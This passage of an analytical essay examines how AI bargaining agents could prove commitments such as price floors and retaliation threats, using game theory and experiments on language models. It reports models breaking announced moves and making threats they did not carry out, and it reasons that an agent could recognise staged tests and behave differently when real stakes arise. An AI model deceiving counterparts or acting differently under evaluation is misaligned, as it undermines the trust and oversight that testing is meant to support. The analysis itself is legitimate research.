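A must cut the feed no later than its kth reply. C must include every transcript that could arise in the meantime, including those in which B tries to talk A out of it.

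Under this predicate, A retaliates when the log records a resale, whether or not one took place. A model responds only to its context, so the predicate cannot guarantee a response to a sale that the tool missed. If B can sell in secret, it may go unpunished even though the predicate is true. A rival who can forge a log entry can also make A cut off B when B has kept its word. Both sides therefore need some assurance about the tool as well as the model.

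The definition must also specify whether accidental resales trigger retaliation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the player whose action it had changed. Such accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and the opponents read the accidents as deliberate. If A's trigger excludes accidental resales, A has to judge B's intentions, and B will always claim the resale was an accident. If the trigger includes them, a software fault on B's side could cost the two parties a total of 140.

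Ordinary threats don't fully specify when to retaliate or how. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) includes a prompt telling an agent in a resource-sharing simulation to announce that it will take 25 units every month, and that it will use up everything if anyone tries to oppose this. The prompt doesn't define opposition, so a complaint might count, and it sets no time limit. It tells the agent to follow through on its threats, but also to increase their intensity when someone opposes it, which the agent could do by writing a fiercer message and leaving the resources alone.

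Even with an exact trigger, the model has to recognise it. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used 101 scenarios in which models were the targets of threats, and tried to make the models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. To check that this did not change the models' behaviour elsewhere, they gave each scenario a variant with a pointless threat, in which the threatened action makes no difference to the target or its goals. A similar design would show whether A can tell a resale from a permitted sale, using three versions of one transcript, with a forbidden resale, a permitted sale and no sale.

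The punishment must be specific enough for an oracle to recognise. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 warned that it would "respond with appropriate measures" if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons. No oracle could determine whether it later did so. Revoking B's access is much easier to check because it is a single command, but A must have permission to issue it, and the command must still be connected to the feed. Leskelä raises the related worry that an agent might open itself to inspection after secretly changing something in its environment.

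A true predicate also doesn't guarantee that the punishment is large enough to deter a breach. If B finds another supplier and would lose only 20 without the feed, B gains 30 − 20 = 10 by breaching. A's commitment then no longer deters B, even though it is as firm as before.

Without a time limit, no transcript could refute the predicate, because A might always cut the feed later. A limit of one reply is the simplest to check and gives B no chance to argue, but A then can't ask about a suspicious log entry before acting on it. The limit counts replies rather than hours, so it does little to ensure that A cuts the feed promptly if the surrounding software can stop calling the model.

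The threat depends on the converse clause, that A does not punish without a trigger. If A cuts the feed regardless of what B does, B gets −100 by keeping its word and −70 by breaking it, so B does better to break it. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise describe a threatened action as one that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking.

### When the predicate is empty

A statement of the form "if the trigger occurs, A retaliates" is true if the trigger never occurs. Suppose B has never resold anything, and C consists of all transcripts of A's dealings with B so far. No context in C contains a resale, so the retaliation clause holds for any agent. An agent that ignores every breach also satisfies the converse clause, since it never cuts the feed. The full predicate is therefore true of an agent that will never retaliate, and a verifier that searches C for a counterexample will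 find none and certify the claim.

A statistical version of the predicate can be almost as vacuous. If one context in 10,000 contains a resale, an agent that never retaliates satisfies the predicate in 99.99 per cent of contexts. B should therefore ask how often A retaliates in contexts that contain a resale, and how many such contexts the test included. The test also needs contexts without a resale, because an agent that always cuts the feed would pass a test that contained only resales.

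The trigger contexts can also be too easy. If B announces its own breach in all of them, the proof doesn't cover cases where B denies it.

The predicate also has a loophole like that of the seller who quits before any offer becomes final. Suppose A sees the log only when it calls the monitoring tool. C may contain many contexts where the log shows a resale, and A may retaliate in all of them, but if A never calls the tool, none of these contexts will arise in practice. The predicate is then true even though B can resell freely. To close the loophole, the software can put the log into every context, or the predicate can require A to check the log at stated intervals.

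### Why this is harder to establish than a price floor

Every low offer tests a price floor, so a seller that has refused 400 offers below 600 has a record that a buyer can examine. A threat that works leaves no such record, because nobody has to carry it out. If B keeps the agreement for ten years, the transcripts will look the same whether A would certainly have cut the feed or never would have. Any breaches that occur are a poor sample, since they come mostly from partners who doubted the threat or had an unusual amount to gain.

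A commitment to retaliate is also harder to prove than a reservation value because carrying it out goes against the agent's interests. A seller with a firm offer of 600 gains by refusing 590, so evidence that a model bargains competently is also some evidence that it will refuse offers below its floor. But cutting the feed after a breach is a pure loss for A, so evidence that A is good at pursuing its payoff is evidence that it won't carry out the threat.

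The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem of credibility central to the study of deterrence. In Payne's summary, Schelling held that credibility depends on communicating resolve and constraining one's own future options, not on material strength alone. Game theorists analyze the problem using subgame perfection. Suppose A plans to cut the feed after a breach and B plans to keep its word. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own plan. A never has to carry out its threat because B never breaches. Subgame perfection also requires each plan to be the best one from every point the game could reach, including points that the plans themselves prevent. After a breach, A gets −40 by cutting the feed and 0 by leaving it on, so A's plan fails this requirement. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, B breaks the agreement and A does nothing.

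So the retaliation predicate says that A would do something, in contexts that may never arise, that an agent maximising these payoffs would not do. (If other partners are watching, cutting the feed might protect A's reputation and pay for itself, but then 40 overstates A's true loss.)

Some language models don't seem to reason backwards in this way. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. The models kept contributing in the last round even when the prompt made clear that it was the last, whereas a player who reasons backwards would stop. But Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which twenty-five models played thirty-eight games and did switch to defecting at the end of a finite game. So we can't safely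 assume that a model will overlook the case against carrying out its own threat.

### Staged breaches

The records contain no breaches, so a tester has to stage them. This is easier with software than with a government. The tester can copy the model, take a real transcript, add a resale to the log and read the reply, then repeat this thousands of times with different resales and excuses.

An agent that weighs only consequences and recognises the test will cut a dummy feed, because it loses nothing and gains a reputation for toughness. The same agent will leave the feed on after a real breach, when cutting it would cost 40, so it could pass every test without ever retaliating in a real case. B has reason to suspect this pattern because it would let A's owner deter B without A ever taking the loss from carrying out the threat. Recognition matters much less for a price floor, since refusing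 590 is the right choice in both a test and a real sale.

A model might detect that a breach is staged from invented company names, suspiciously convenient timing, or tools that return nothing. Its response could then differ from what it would do with a real feed, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Teo concludes that the Qwen models choose how to play based on a game's general category and pay little attention to its details. If so, a model that takes a staged breach for a textbook exercise may give the textbook answer.

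Payne and Alloui-Cros faced a milder form of the problem, because their models' training data probably included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. To make memorised strategies less useful, they gave each match a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, depending on the tournament. This may have helped, but the prompt still made it clear that the situation was a game, since it stated the rules and payoffs.

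One could add a condition that A makes the same decision in any two contexts that differ only in signs that the breach is staged. Like monotonicity, this condition compares two outputs. But someone has to list the signs, and the model may rely on one that nobody thought of. A proof would do better than a test, provided its region included both real and staged breaches, because a model that treated them differently would make the predicate false.

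### Whether language models follow through

Several recent experiments compare what models announce with what they do. The largest is by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, who put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six classic games. In each round an agent wrote a private plan, announced its move to the others and then chose its actual move. Nothing bound it to the announcement. The experiment covered three models and about 126,000 agent-rounds. In groups made up of a single model, the rate at which agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game:

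| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

These were announcements of an agent's own next move rather than threats with a trigger, so they don't test the retaliation predicate directly. They do show that a model's announcement is very weak evidence of what it will do, and that we can infer little about its honesty in one game from its honesty in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in Weakest Link, where the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. In the Diner's Dilemma, where the players split a restaurant bill, it broke all of them in the opening round but only 6 per cent in the next.

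In the Diner's Dilemma, an expensive order benefits whoever places it and harms the others. The Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, mostly by announcing an expensive order and then choosing a cheap one, which looks a lot like an empty threat. They averaged 2.99 points each, against 2.00 if everyone orders the expensive meal. The measure counts this harmless change of mind the same as a betrayal. The direction matters for a retaliation predicate, because an agent that announces harm and then relents violates the retaliation clause, while one that does harm without a trigger violates the converse.

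When a model broke its announcement, its private plan usually already included the break. In the games with the most broken announcements, this was true of over 90 per cent of the breaks. Reading A's plan may still not tell B whether A would cut the feed. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the move, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's plans included only 4.5 per cent of its breaks.

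Payne and Alloui-Cros studied how models respond to defection across seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments and almost 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was ruinous, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. The models were mostly small and are now old. A bigger difficulty is that retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma requires no sacrifice in the round itself, because defecting always earns more in that round: 1 instead of 0 against a defector, and 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator. In one published rationale, Gemini defected against an opponent that had defected twice, and explained that it wanted to maximise its points in the short term. That satisfies a retaliation clause by accident, and a model following the same reasoning would leave the data feed on.

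A fairer test would require an agent to give something up in order to punish, as A does when it cuts the feed. Teo modelled the shared-pot game on a human experiment, one version of which had a second stage where players saw one another's contributions and could then pay to punish. This option increases cooperation among people. In a game like that, a low contribution would be the natural trigger for punishment.

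Payne's simulated nuclear crises come closest to a test of threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns. In each turn, a model signalled what it intended to do and separately chose an action, both on a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the steps on the ladder scores that rose to 1,000 at the violent end, and did not show them to the models. An action counted as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other. GPT-5.2 matched 75.3 per cent of its signals, Claude 71.7 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Their actions were milder than their signals in 14.8, 10.5 and 25.8 per cent of cases, and more violent in the rest.

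Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 27 per cent of them and held its position or escalated after the rest. A successful deterrent leaves no record of retaliation to check, but so many of these threats failed that the games could in principle supply a good number of cases where X happened. The 27 per cent measures only how opponents responded, so testing a retaliation predicate would require checking each threat for whether X happened and whether Y followed. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and consistently failed to back them with matching action, while Claude made 34 and acted more consistently with its threats.

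GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in those with a deadline, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 100 per cent of games with a deadline, up from 17 per cent. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On the last of those turns it signalled 350 but acted at 80, and on the next it chose a nuclear campaign scored at 725. Claude and Gemini both lost games after mistaking such restraint for a lack of resolve. A retaliation predicate tested only on open-ended talks could therefore be badly wrong, in either direction, about talks with a time limit. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The sample is also small, at 21 games.

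The same games provide some evidence about how much loss the models will tolerate. The ladder included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The most accommodating action they chose, a return to the starting position, accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. If these models have a level of loss at which they concede, it is higher than any the simulation imposed. The losses were fictional, though, and a model that holds out when playing a head of state with a reputation to protect may concede more readily when negotiating over a data feed.

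Payne's results also suggest why B should insist on the converse clause. When Claude played against itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Payne takes this as a sign that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. This was a single game, though, and there is another possible explanation. Across the tournament, 60 to 70 per cent of Claude's mid-level and high-level actions were more violent than it had announced, so an opponent could trust Claude to act on its threats and still have no assurance that holding back would prevent an attack.

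## Whether a proven predicate reveals a value or makes a commitment

The seller agent has a firm offer of 600, and the second buyer would pay up to 900. Suppose the owner builds the agent to refuse anything below 800. The floor predicate at 800 is then true, and the owner may be able to prove it, but the seller's reservation value is still 600. A buyer who checks the proof learns how the agent will behave, and perhaps nothing about what a deal is worth to the seller.

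### A bluff that binds

The argument that the proof reveals no value has four steps:

1. The floor predicate at 800 concerns only the agent's replies.
2. An owner can make this true whatever its outside option is, for instance with a one-line price filter.
3. So the predicate can be true of a seller with a reservation value of 600 and of a seller with a reservation value of 800.
4. If both sellers are equally likely to prove it, the proof gives the buyer no reason to think it faces one rather than the other.

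The argument is weakest at the "if" in step 4. A high floor can lose deals, and a lost deal costs more to a seller with a low reservation value. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 600 to 900, and proves that it will sell at p and no lower. With a reservation value of s, it expects to gain (p − s)(900 − p)/300, which is largest at p = (900 + s)/2. A seller with a reservation value of 600 would choose a floor of 750, and one with a reservation value of 700 would choose 800. A buyer who knows all this can infer a reservation value of 700 from a proven floor of 800. But the inference relies on the owner's beliefs and its skill in choosing p, which the predicate doesn't cover. It also fails if the seller knows that the buyer's limit is 900, because every seller would then choose a floor just under 900.

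Correctly inferring that 790 would suit the seller very well does the buyer little good, because the agent will still refuse it. Unlike an ordinary bluffer who has been found out, the agent can't back down. Schelling states the general idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

The $100 dispute from the opening section, where a fight is worth 30 to a soft B and 45 to a tough one, works the same way. A soft B can build an agent that fights any demand above 55, and prove that it does. A then does best to demand 55, which leaves the soft B with 45 instead of 30. If both kinds of B do this, the fights stop, but A gets 55 instead of the 62 it used to expect, and it still doesn't know which kind of B it faces. B also has no reason to stop at 45. A fight is worth only 30 to A, so B could prove that it fights any demand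 above 31, and keep 69.

### Thresholds that follow the outside option

One reply is that the seller should prove a floor that moves with its outside option, rather than a fixed one. If the agent's threshold moves this way, as responsiveness requires, its behaviour looks much more like that of an agent with a real reservation value. The seller could prove the floor and acceptance predicates for whatever outside option the prompt states, from 500 to 900.

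This is better evidence, and language models don't produce it by default. Only one of the twelve models in the SILICA study moved its threshold to the level the payoffs implied. But an owner who knows that buyers reward this pattern can produce it deliberately. For example, a rule that accepts any price at least 200 above the stated outside option responds fully to changes in that option, but it gives a seller with a firm offer of 600 a threshold of 800. So the buyer has to insist that the threshold is at the right level as well as that it moves with the outside option.

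The owner also writes the prompt. An agent that provably accepts 600 when its prompt gives an outside option of 600 will refuse 790 if the owner types 800 instead. The proof covers how the agent responds to a number, so the buyer still needs evidence that the number is true, such as the rival offer, digitally signed by the rival. With both the proof and the signed offer, the buyer could infer a reservation value of 600 (apart from costs like shipping that the prompt leaves out). Most of the information about value comes from the signed offer, and the predicate only adds that the agent will act on it.

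### Who gains from which proof

A seller might never want to provide that much. Suppose that without proofs the two sides would split the difference at 750 and gain 150 each. If the seller proves that it rejects offers below 800 and accepts offers from 800 upwards, and the buyer then makes a final offer, the buyer offers 800. The seller gains 200 and the buyer 100. If the seller instead proves that it accepts offers from 600 upwards, the buyer offers 600 and takes the whole gain of 300.

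The seller wants to prove a high floor, while the buyer wants the seller to prove that it would accept a low price. Proving the acceptance predicate is useful to the seller only at a price it would be happy to receive, where the proof reassures the buyer that meeting the floor will close the deal.

Economists have studied a mirror image of this problem, in which a buyer can prove what a good is worth to it before a monopolist sets the price. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that if the buyer's messages are unverifiable, the monopolist charges the same price in every equilibrium as if the buyer had said nothing. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, find that the option of proof never makes any buyer better off if the only choices are to prove the exact value or stay silent, because a monopolist who knows the exact value sets the price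 equal to it.

Proving only a range can instead benefit both sides. Suppose the buyer's value for the good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without disclosure, the monopolist charges 50. Ali and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which buyers prove only that their value lies between 50 and 100, or between 25 and 50, and so on, with each range half as wide as the last. The monopolist's best price for each range is its lower end. A buyer with a value of 40, who would buy nothing at a price of 50, pays 25 and gains 15. On average, the buyer's gain rises from 12.5 to 16.7 and the monopolist's from 25 to 33.3.

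The seller agent's nearest equivalent to a range is to prove that it accepts any offer from 650 up, instead of from 600, which assures the buyer of a deal and leaves the seller a gain of at least 50. But the equilibrium depends on proofs about value. A buyer with a value of 80 can't prove that its value lies between 25 and 50, though it can easily build an agent that refuses to pay more than 25. If buyers could prove only their behaviour, those with high values would copy those with low values, and the seller could no longer infer values from the ranges.

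Competition can also make proving flexibility worthwhile. In another example by Ali and colleagues, a consumer lives near one of two shops. The consumer proves its location to the distant shop, which cuts its price to zero to win the sale, and hides it from the near one. The near shop then has to lower its price from 2 to 1. A seller with several bidders might likewise gain by proving to a reluctant bidder that a modest offer would succeed.

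### When both sides prove a floor

The buyer can bind its agent too. Suppose it can prove that the agent never pays more than 700 and always accepts a final price of 700 or less, while the seller can prove a floor at 800 and acceptance from there upwards. They decide at the same time:

| | Buyer proves nothing | Buyer proves a ceiling of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller proves nothing | Price 750: each gains 150 | Price 700: seller 100, buyer 200 |
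| Seller proves a floor of 800 | Price 800: seller 200, buyer 100 | No deal: each gains 0 |

In the bottom right cell, both proofs are valid and both sides believe them, but 300 is lost. Each side does better to bind itself if it thinks the other will do so with a probability below one third. If each binds itself with a probability of one third, neither has a reason to change. They then lose one deal in nine, and each gains about 133 on average, compared with 150 if neither could prove anything.

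Clifton argues that stronger credibility can't solve this, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. One remedy Clifton describes is to fall back on a second round of bargaining if the commitments turn out to be incompatible. In this example, a partial fallback would make things worse. If a clash left each side with 50 instead of nothing, each would commit half the time and the average gain would fall to 125. A fallback to 750 would avoid the loss completely, but both sides would then commit, clash and end up where they would have been without proofs.

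These figures assume that the commitments are certain to hold. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies players who don't know whether they will still be committed when the talks begin, which is roughly the position of an owner who might override its agent. As the power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises a weighted product of the two sides' gains. With equal weights, that deal is 750 here.

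### Unravelling

Suppose now that B can prove what the fight is worth to it, and that this is 30, 35, 40 or 45 with equal probability. Suppose also, for simplicity, that A concedes whatever it believes the fight is worth to B. If B never proves its value, A concedes the average, 37.5. If B's value is 40 or 45, it does better to prove it. A silent B must then have a value of 30 or 35, so A concedes 32.5, and B does better to prove a value of 35 too. B then stays silent only if its value is 30, so A can infer that value as well, a result economists call unravelling.

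Unravelling can stop early if proof is expensive. If a proof costs 4, a B with a value of 35 would keep only 31 after proving it, so it stays silent and gets 32.5. Doubt about whether B can prove its value has a similar effect. If half of all Bs have no means of proof, a silent B may just be unable to prove its value, and A's estimate of that value rises to about 35.8. A B with a value of 35 would then stay silent even if proof were free. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both cases as versions of one model, in which each party privately knows its own cost of disclosure and that cost is infinite for a party that can't prove its value. The paper also shows that costs don't always stop unravelling. If very low values are common enough, silence lowers the estimate of a party's value so much that almost any party would pay to disclose.

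Being able to prove the truth can leave a party worse off on average. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI adviser knows which and can prove it publicly. Without the adviser, the attacker launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the adviser, a strong defender's strength is proven, so the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5. The defender would prefer an adviser that had promised never to speak, but once the adviser knows that the defender is strong, it has a strong incentive to prove it.

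Unravelling requires a fact that weak parties can't prove, and a floor predicate isn't one, because a soft B can prove a high floor as easily as a tough B can. If B proves no floor, A can conclude only that B either can't bind its agent or prefers to keep it flexible.

### Programs that read each other

The commitments so far do not depend on what the other side has committed to. A program could instead read its counterpart's code and act accordingly. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each player 1. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two copies earn 3 each. A player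 who switches to any other program faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. A pair of programs with this property is a program equilibrium.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) criticises such early designs as brittle because they depend on an exact match, so one extra space in the code would turn cooperation into defection. A later program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

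Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to partial transparency, where a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A certificate for a floor predicate would provide partial transparency, because it rules out every program that sells below the floor but doesn't show which of the remaining programs the opponent is. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible. But every player in that game knows the payoffs, so no one has a reservation value to hide.

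### The country that refuses inspection

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds private information to commitment games. Each player has a type, which is everything it privately knows, such as its strength. Each player submits a commitment device, a rule that reads the other players' devices and determines whether the player discloses its type to each of them and how it acts. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold its type but can't disclose a false one.

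Their main result is a folk theorem, a proof that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium exactly when some joint policy can produce it and each player gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it as harshly as possible and hid their types from it. These payoffs include efficient ones, in which nobody wastes anything on a fight. To reach such an equilibrium, every player submits the same device. If all the devices match, they disclose the players' types to one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player's device differs, the others punish that player and tell it nothing.

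The theorem assumes that types are verifiable, that the players start with the same beliefs about one another's types, that devices can read one another, and that everyone can see a common random signal. It shows that nobody gains by abandoning the plan alone, but not how the players would come to choose the same plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that can cooperate without being exact copies, though these programs are slightly exploitable because each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. If the highest payoff in the game is u, a cheat gains at most u((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1), or about 2 when u is 100 and ε is 1 per cent.

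Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it won't attack on a guess. Inspectors assessing the army would also find the weak point.

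*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, derives when this leads to war. Suppose a weak country 2 would win with probability 0.4 and a strong one with probability 0.7, and war costs each side 0.1. War is worth 0.3 to a weak country 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. If country 1 thinks the probability of a strong army is below 0.6, it offers 0.3, and a strong country 2 fights. Inspection would raise the offer to 0.6, which is no better than war, and would expose the weak point, so country 2 turns the inspectors away. A conditional device lets it admit them on the condition that country 1 has committed to concede 0.7 and to leave the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

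### Whether one proven fact would be enough

If country 2 could prove its chance of winning and nothing else, it would have no reason to refuse. DiGiovanni and Clifton confirm that conditional disclosure is then unnecessary in this example, because ordinary unravelling reveals country 2's strength while its weak point stays secret. Clifton agrees but warns that restricting what a party discloses may be difficult.

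Country 2 could prove an input-output predicate, such as that its negotiating agent refuses any share below 0.6, without revealing where its army's weak point is. But a weak country 2 could prove the same thing, so country 1 would still need evidence about the army to learn how strong it is. The proof might still prevent the war by binding country 2 to its demand, since country 1 would probably concede 0.6 whether country 2 was strong or weak.

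Checking the predicate might also expose other information. If country 1 has to examine all the weights, it may find everything else they contain. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise this worry about networks without cleanly separated modules. They suggest separating the code for strategy from the code for private information, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed box. The copies inspect each other and report only what the devices permit, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything more.

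Sometimes a party needs to prove a fact that its opponent could use against it. In an appendix, DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a village at the foot of a mountain, with its warriors camped somewhere above. Tougher warriors camp higher up. An enemy wants to land paratroopers close to the warriors, while the village wants the paratroopers to land far from its houses. The village can prove any true fact about the camp without using any resources, but in the equilibrium the appendix describes, only villages with fairly tough warriors do so. The others keep quiet because an enemy that has to guess will land further up the mountain, and these villages end up in fights that a better bargain would have avoided.

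### A model without private information

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) leaves out private information. Two agents, Alice and Bob, first decide which commitments to make and when. Each eventually settles on a program that takes information about the other's program as input. Each program then outputs its demands and a policy for the outside option if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource. Otherwise, each follows its policy, which may be to fight.

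A floor predicate fits this model, since DiGiovanni gives never accepting less than 50 per cent as an example of a commitment. The model gives another reason to be wary of proving acceptance. Alice might run a program that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. A buyer who had proved that its agent accepts any price up to 900 would pay 900 to a seller running such a program.

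The commitment games assume that players choose their devices simultaneously and reach an equilibrium. In the 2026 model, agents can commit in stages, and DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they predict each other correctly, so they risk making incompatible demands. An agent may also refuse to look at the other's commitments. If Bob knows that Alice can't see his demand, he has less reason to make an extreme one, though he can refuse to look at her commitments too.

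DiGiovanni accepts that real agents will have private information but doesn't expect it to change the case for the most promising ways to reduce conflict. That may be true of those remedies, but private information still matters to a seller choosing which floor to prove. If the second buyer's limit were 780 instead of 900, a floor at 800 would prevent a deal worth 180, even though the buyer had made no commitment.

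## Which negotiation contexts the predicate covers

A seller agent can keep to its price floor in one set of negotiations and sell below it in another, with the same weights and instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over 50 real products. Each seller had the wholesale cost and instructions to reject any price below it. The buyers' budgets came in five levels, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. OpenAI's o4-mini never sold at a loss at the four higher levels, but occasionally did at the lowest, where the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, sold at a loss in almost 18.5 per cent of cases at that lowest level.

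The sellers did not know the budget. All that changed in o4-mini's context was what the buyer wrote. So a floor predicate for o4-mini is false if its context region C includes buyers this poor, and may well be true if C leaves them out. (GPT-4o read off the prices and decided whether there was a deal, so some of o4-mini's few failures may be the judge's mistakes.)

The strength of a statement that begins "for every context c in C" depends on which negotiations C includes. A claim about one transcript covers too little, while a claim about every possible negotiation covers ones that nobody will ever hold and is probably false of every current language model. A useful C lies somewhere in between, and there are several ways to define it.

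### Small changes to one transcript

The usual region for image networks comes from local robustness, where each pixel may differ from its value in a known picture by at most a small number ε. This suits images because a slight change in brightness doesn't alter what a picture shows.

Even for images, such regions cover very little. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that, on a standard set of handwritten digits, regions around the training images covered none of the test images. A newly written 1 can be further from the nearest training image than a doctored image that the network classifies as an 8, so a region small enough to exclude the doctored image also excludes the new 1. When they instead defined regions by which neurons were active, the regions covered up to 84 per cent of the test images. A seller could define its region this way too,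 but a buyer could not tell from reading a transcript whether the negotiation was inside the region, because checking would require running the network.

The scheme doesn't work well for text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so one can draw the same kind of region around a transcript, but most points in it don't correspond to any text. A small change to the text can also reverse its meaning, as when "I can pay 590" becomes "I can't pay 590".

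Researchers have therefore replaced ε with lists of synonyms. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) allows up to eight substitutes for each word. One network it verifies is a single-layer sentiment classifier that reads at most 32 tokens. If every token were a word with eight substitutes, the region would contain 9³² texts (about 3 × 10³⁰), but all of them would be rewordings of the same passage. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) obtains guarantees for BERT, a far larger model, without examining its internals. But the guarantee applies to the combined output on many random rewordings of a text, so a seller who wanted it would have to run its agent that way in real negotiations. *Text-CRS* (2023) criticises earlier methods for treating all synonyms as equally likely, when "excellent" is closer to "good" than "admirable" is.

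If the predicate covers only versions of one transcript with words replaced by synonyms, it leaves out nearly everything that matters in a negotiation, such as a new argument, another round or a threat. The party that runs the proof also chooses the original transcript, so a seller running it could choose one in which the buyer makes two polite offers and gives up.

### Templates and grammars

A template fixes the wording and leaves slots for the parts that vary. The seller's template might be "Round [1 to 10]. The buyer offers [200 to 599] for the [item]. This offer is [final / not final]." With 20 items, there are 10 × 400 × 20 × 2 = 160,000 contexts. If the software always picks the most likely token, running it on every context can prove the floor predicate for the whole template without any mathematical analysis of the network.

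The template omits anything that doesn't fit its slots, including the buyer's reasons and the earlier rounds. If the seller writes the template, the buyer has no reason to follow it. If a marketplace writes it and requires everyone to negotiate through it, no other contexts can arise, so the proof covers the actual negotiations. But adding earlier rounds to the template soon produces too many contexts to run them all. Ten earlier offers, each at one of 1,000 prices, can form 10³⁰ sequences.

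A grammar, which is a set of rules for building messages out of parts, is more flexible. For example, a message might consist of a greeting, then one or more reasons, then an offer. With 20 greetings, 50 reasons and up to three reasons per message, there are 20 × (50 + 50² + 50³), or about 2.6 million, ways to reach the offer. If the rules allow any number of reasons, the set is infinite, and a proof has to use the structure of the messages because they can't all be tested one by one.

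A simple program can check whether a message belongs to a grammar, so both sides can tell which messages are covered. The grammar leaves out any reason its author did not think of, and a buyer has an incentive to find one. The buyer could help write the grammar and add what it plans to say, but that would reveal its tactics.

### Distributions over prompts

One can also give each context a probability. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing this. The user builds a graph in which, for example, the nodes are questions and the edges join related questions. A short program then draws a random path through the graph and uses templates to turn it into a prompt. For the seller agent, the nodes could be a buyer's tactics, such as making a very low offer, citing a rival seller or pleading poverty. A path through five of them would give a five-round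 transcript.

A distribution can cover far more varied contexts than a template because nobody has to run every context. But the predicate then only limits how often violations occur, rather than applying to every context, and contexts with a tiny probability have almost no effect on whether it holds.

Whoever writes the program chooses how much weight each context gets as well as which contexts to include, and the weights can matter more. Suppose an agent sells below its floor in 10 per cent of talks with pushy buyers and never with anyone else. If half the buyers in the distribution are pushy, the overall rate is 5 per cent. If one in a hundred is, the rate is 0.1 per cent. Two people who agree on how the agent behaves with each kind of buyer could therefore disagree about whether it passes, because they weight the buyers differently.

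### True but useless

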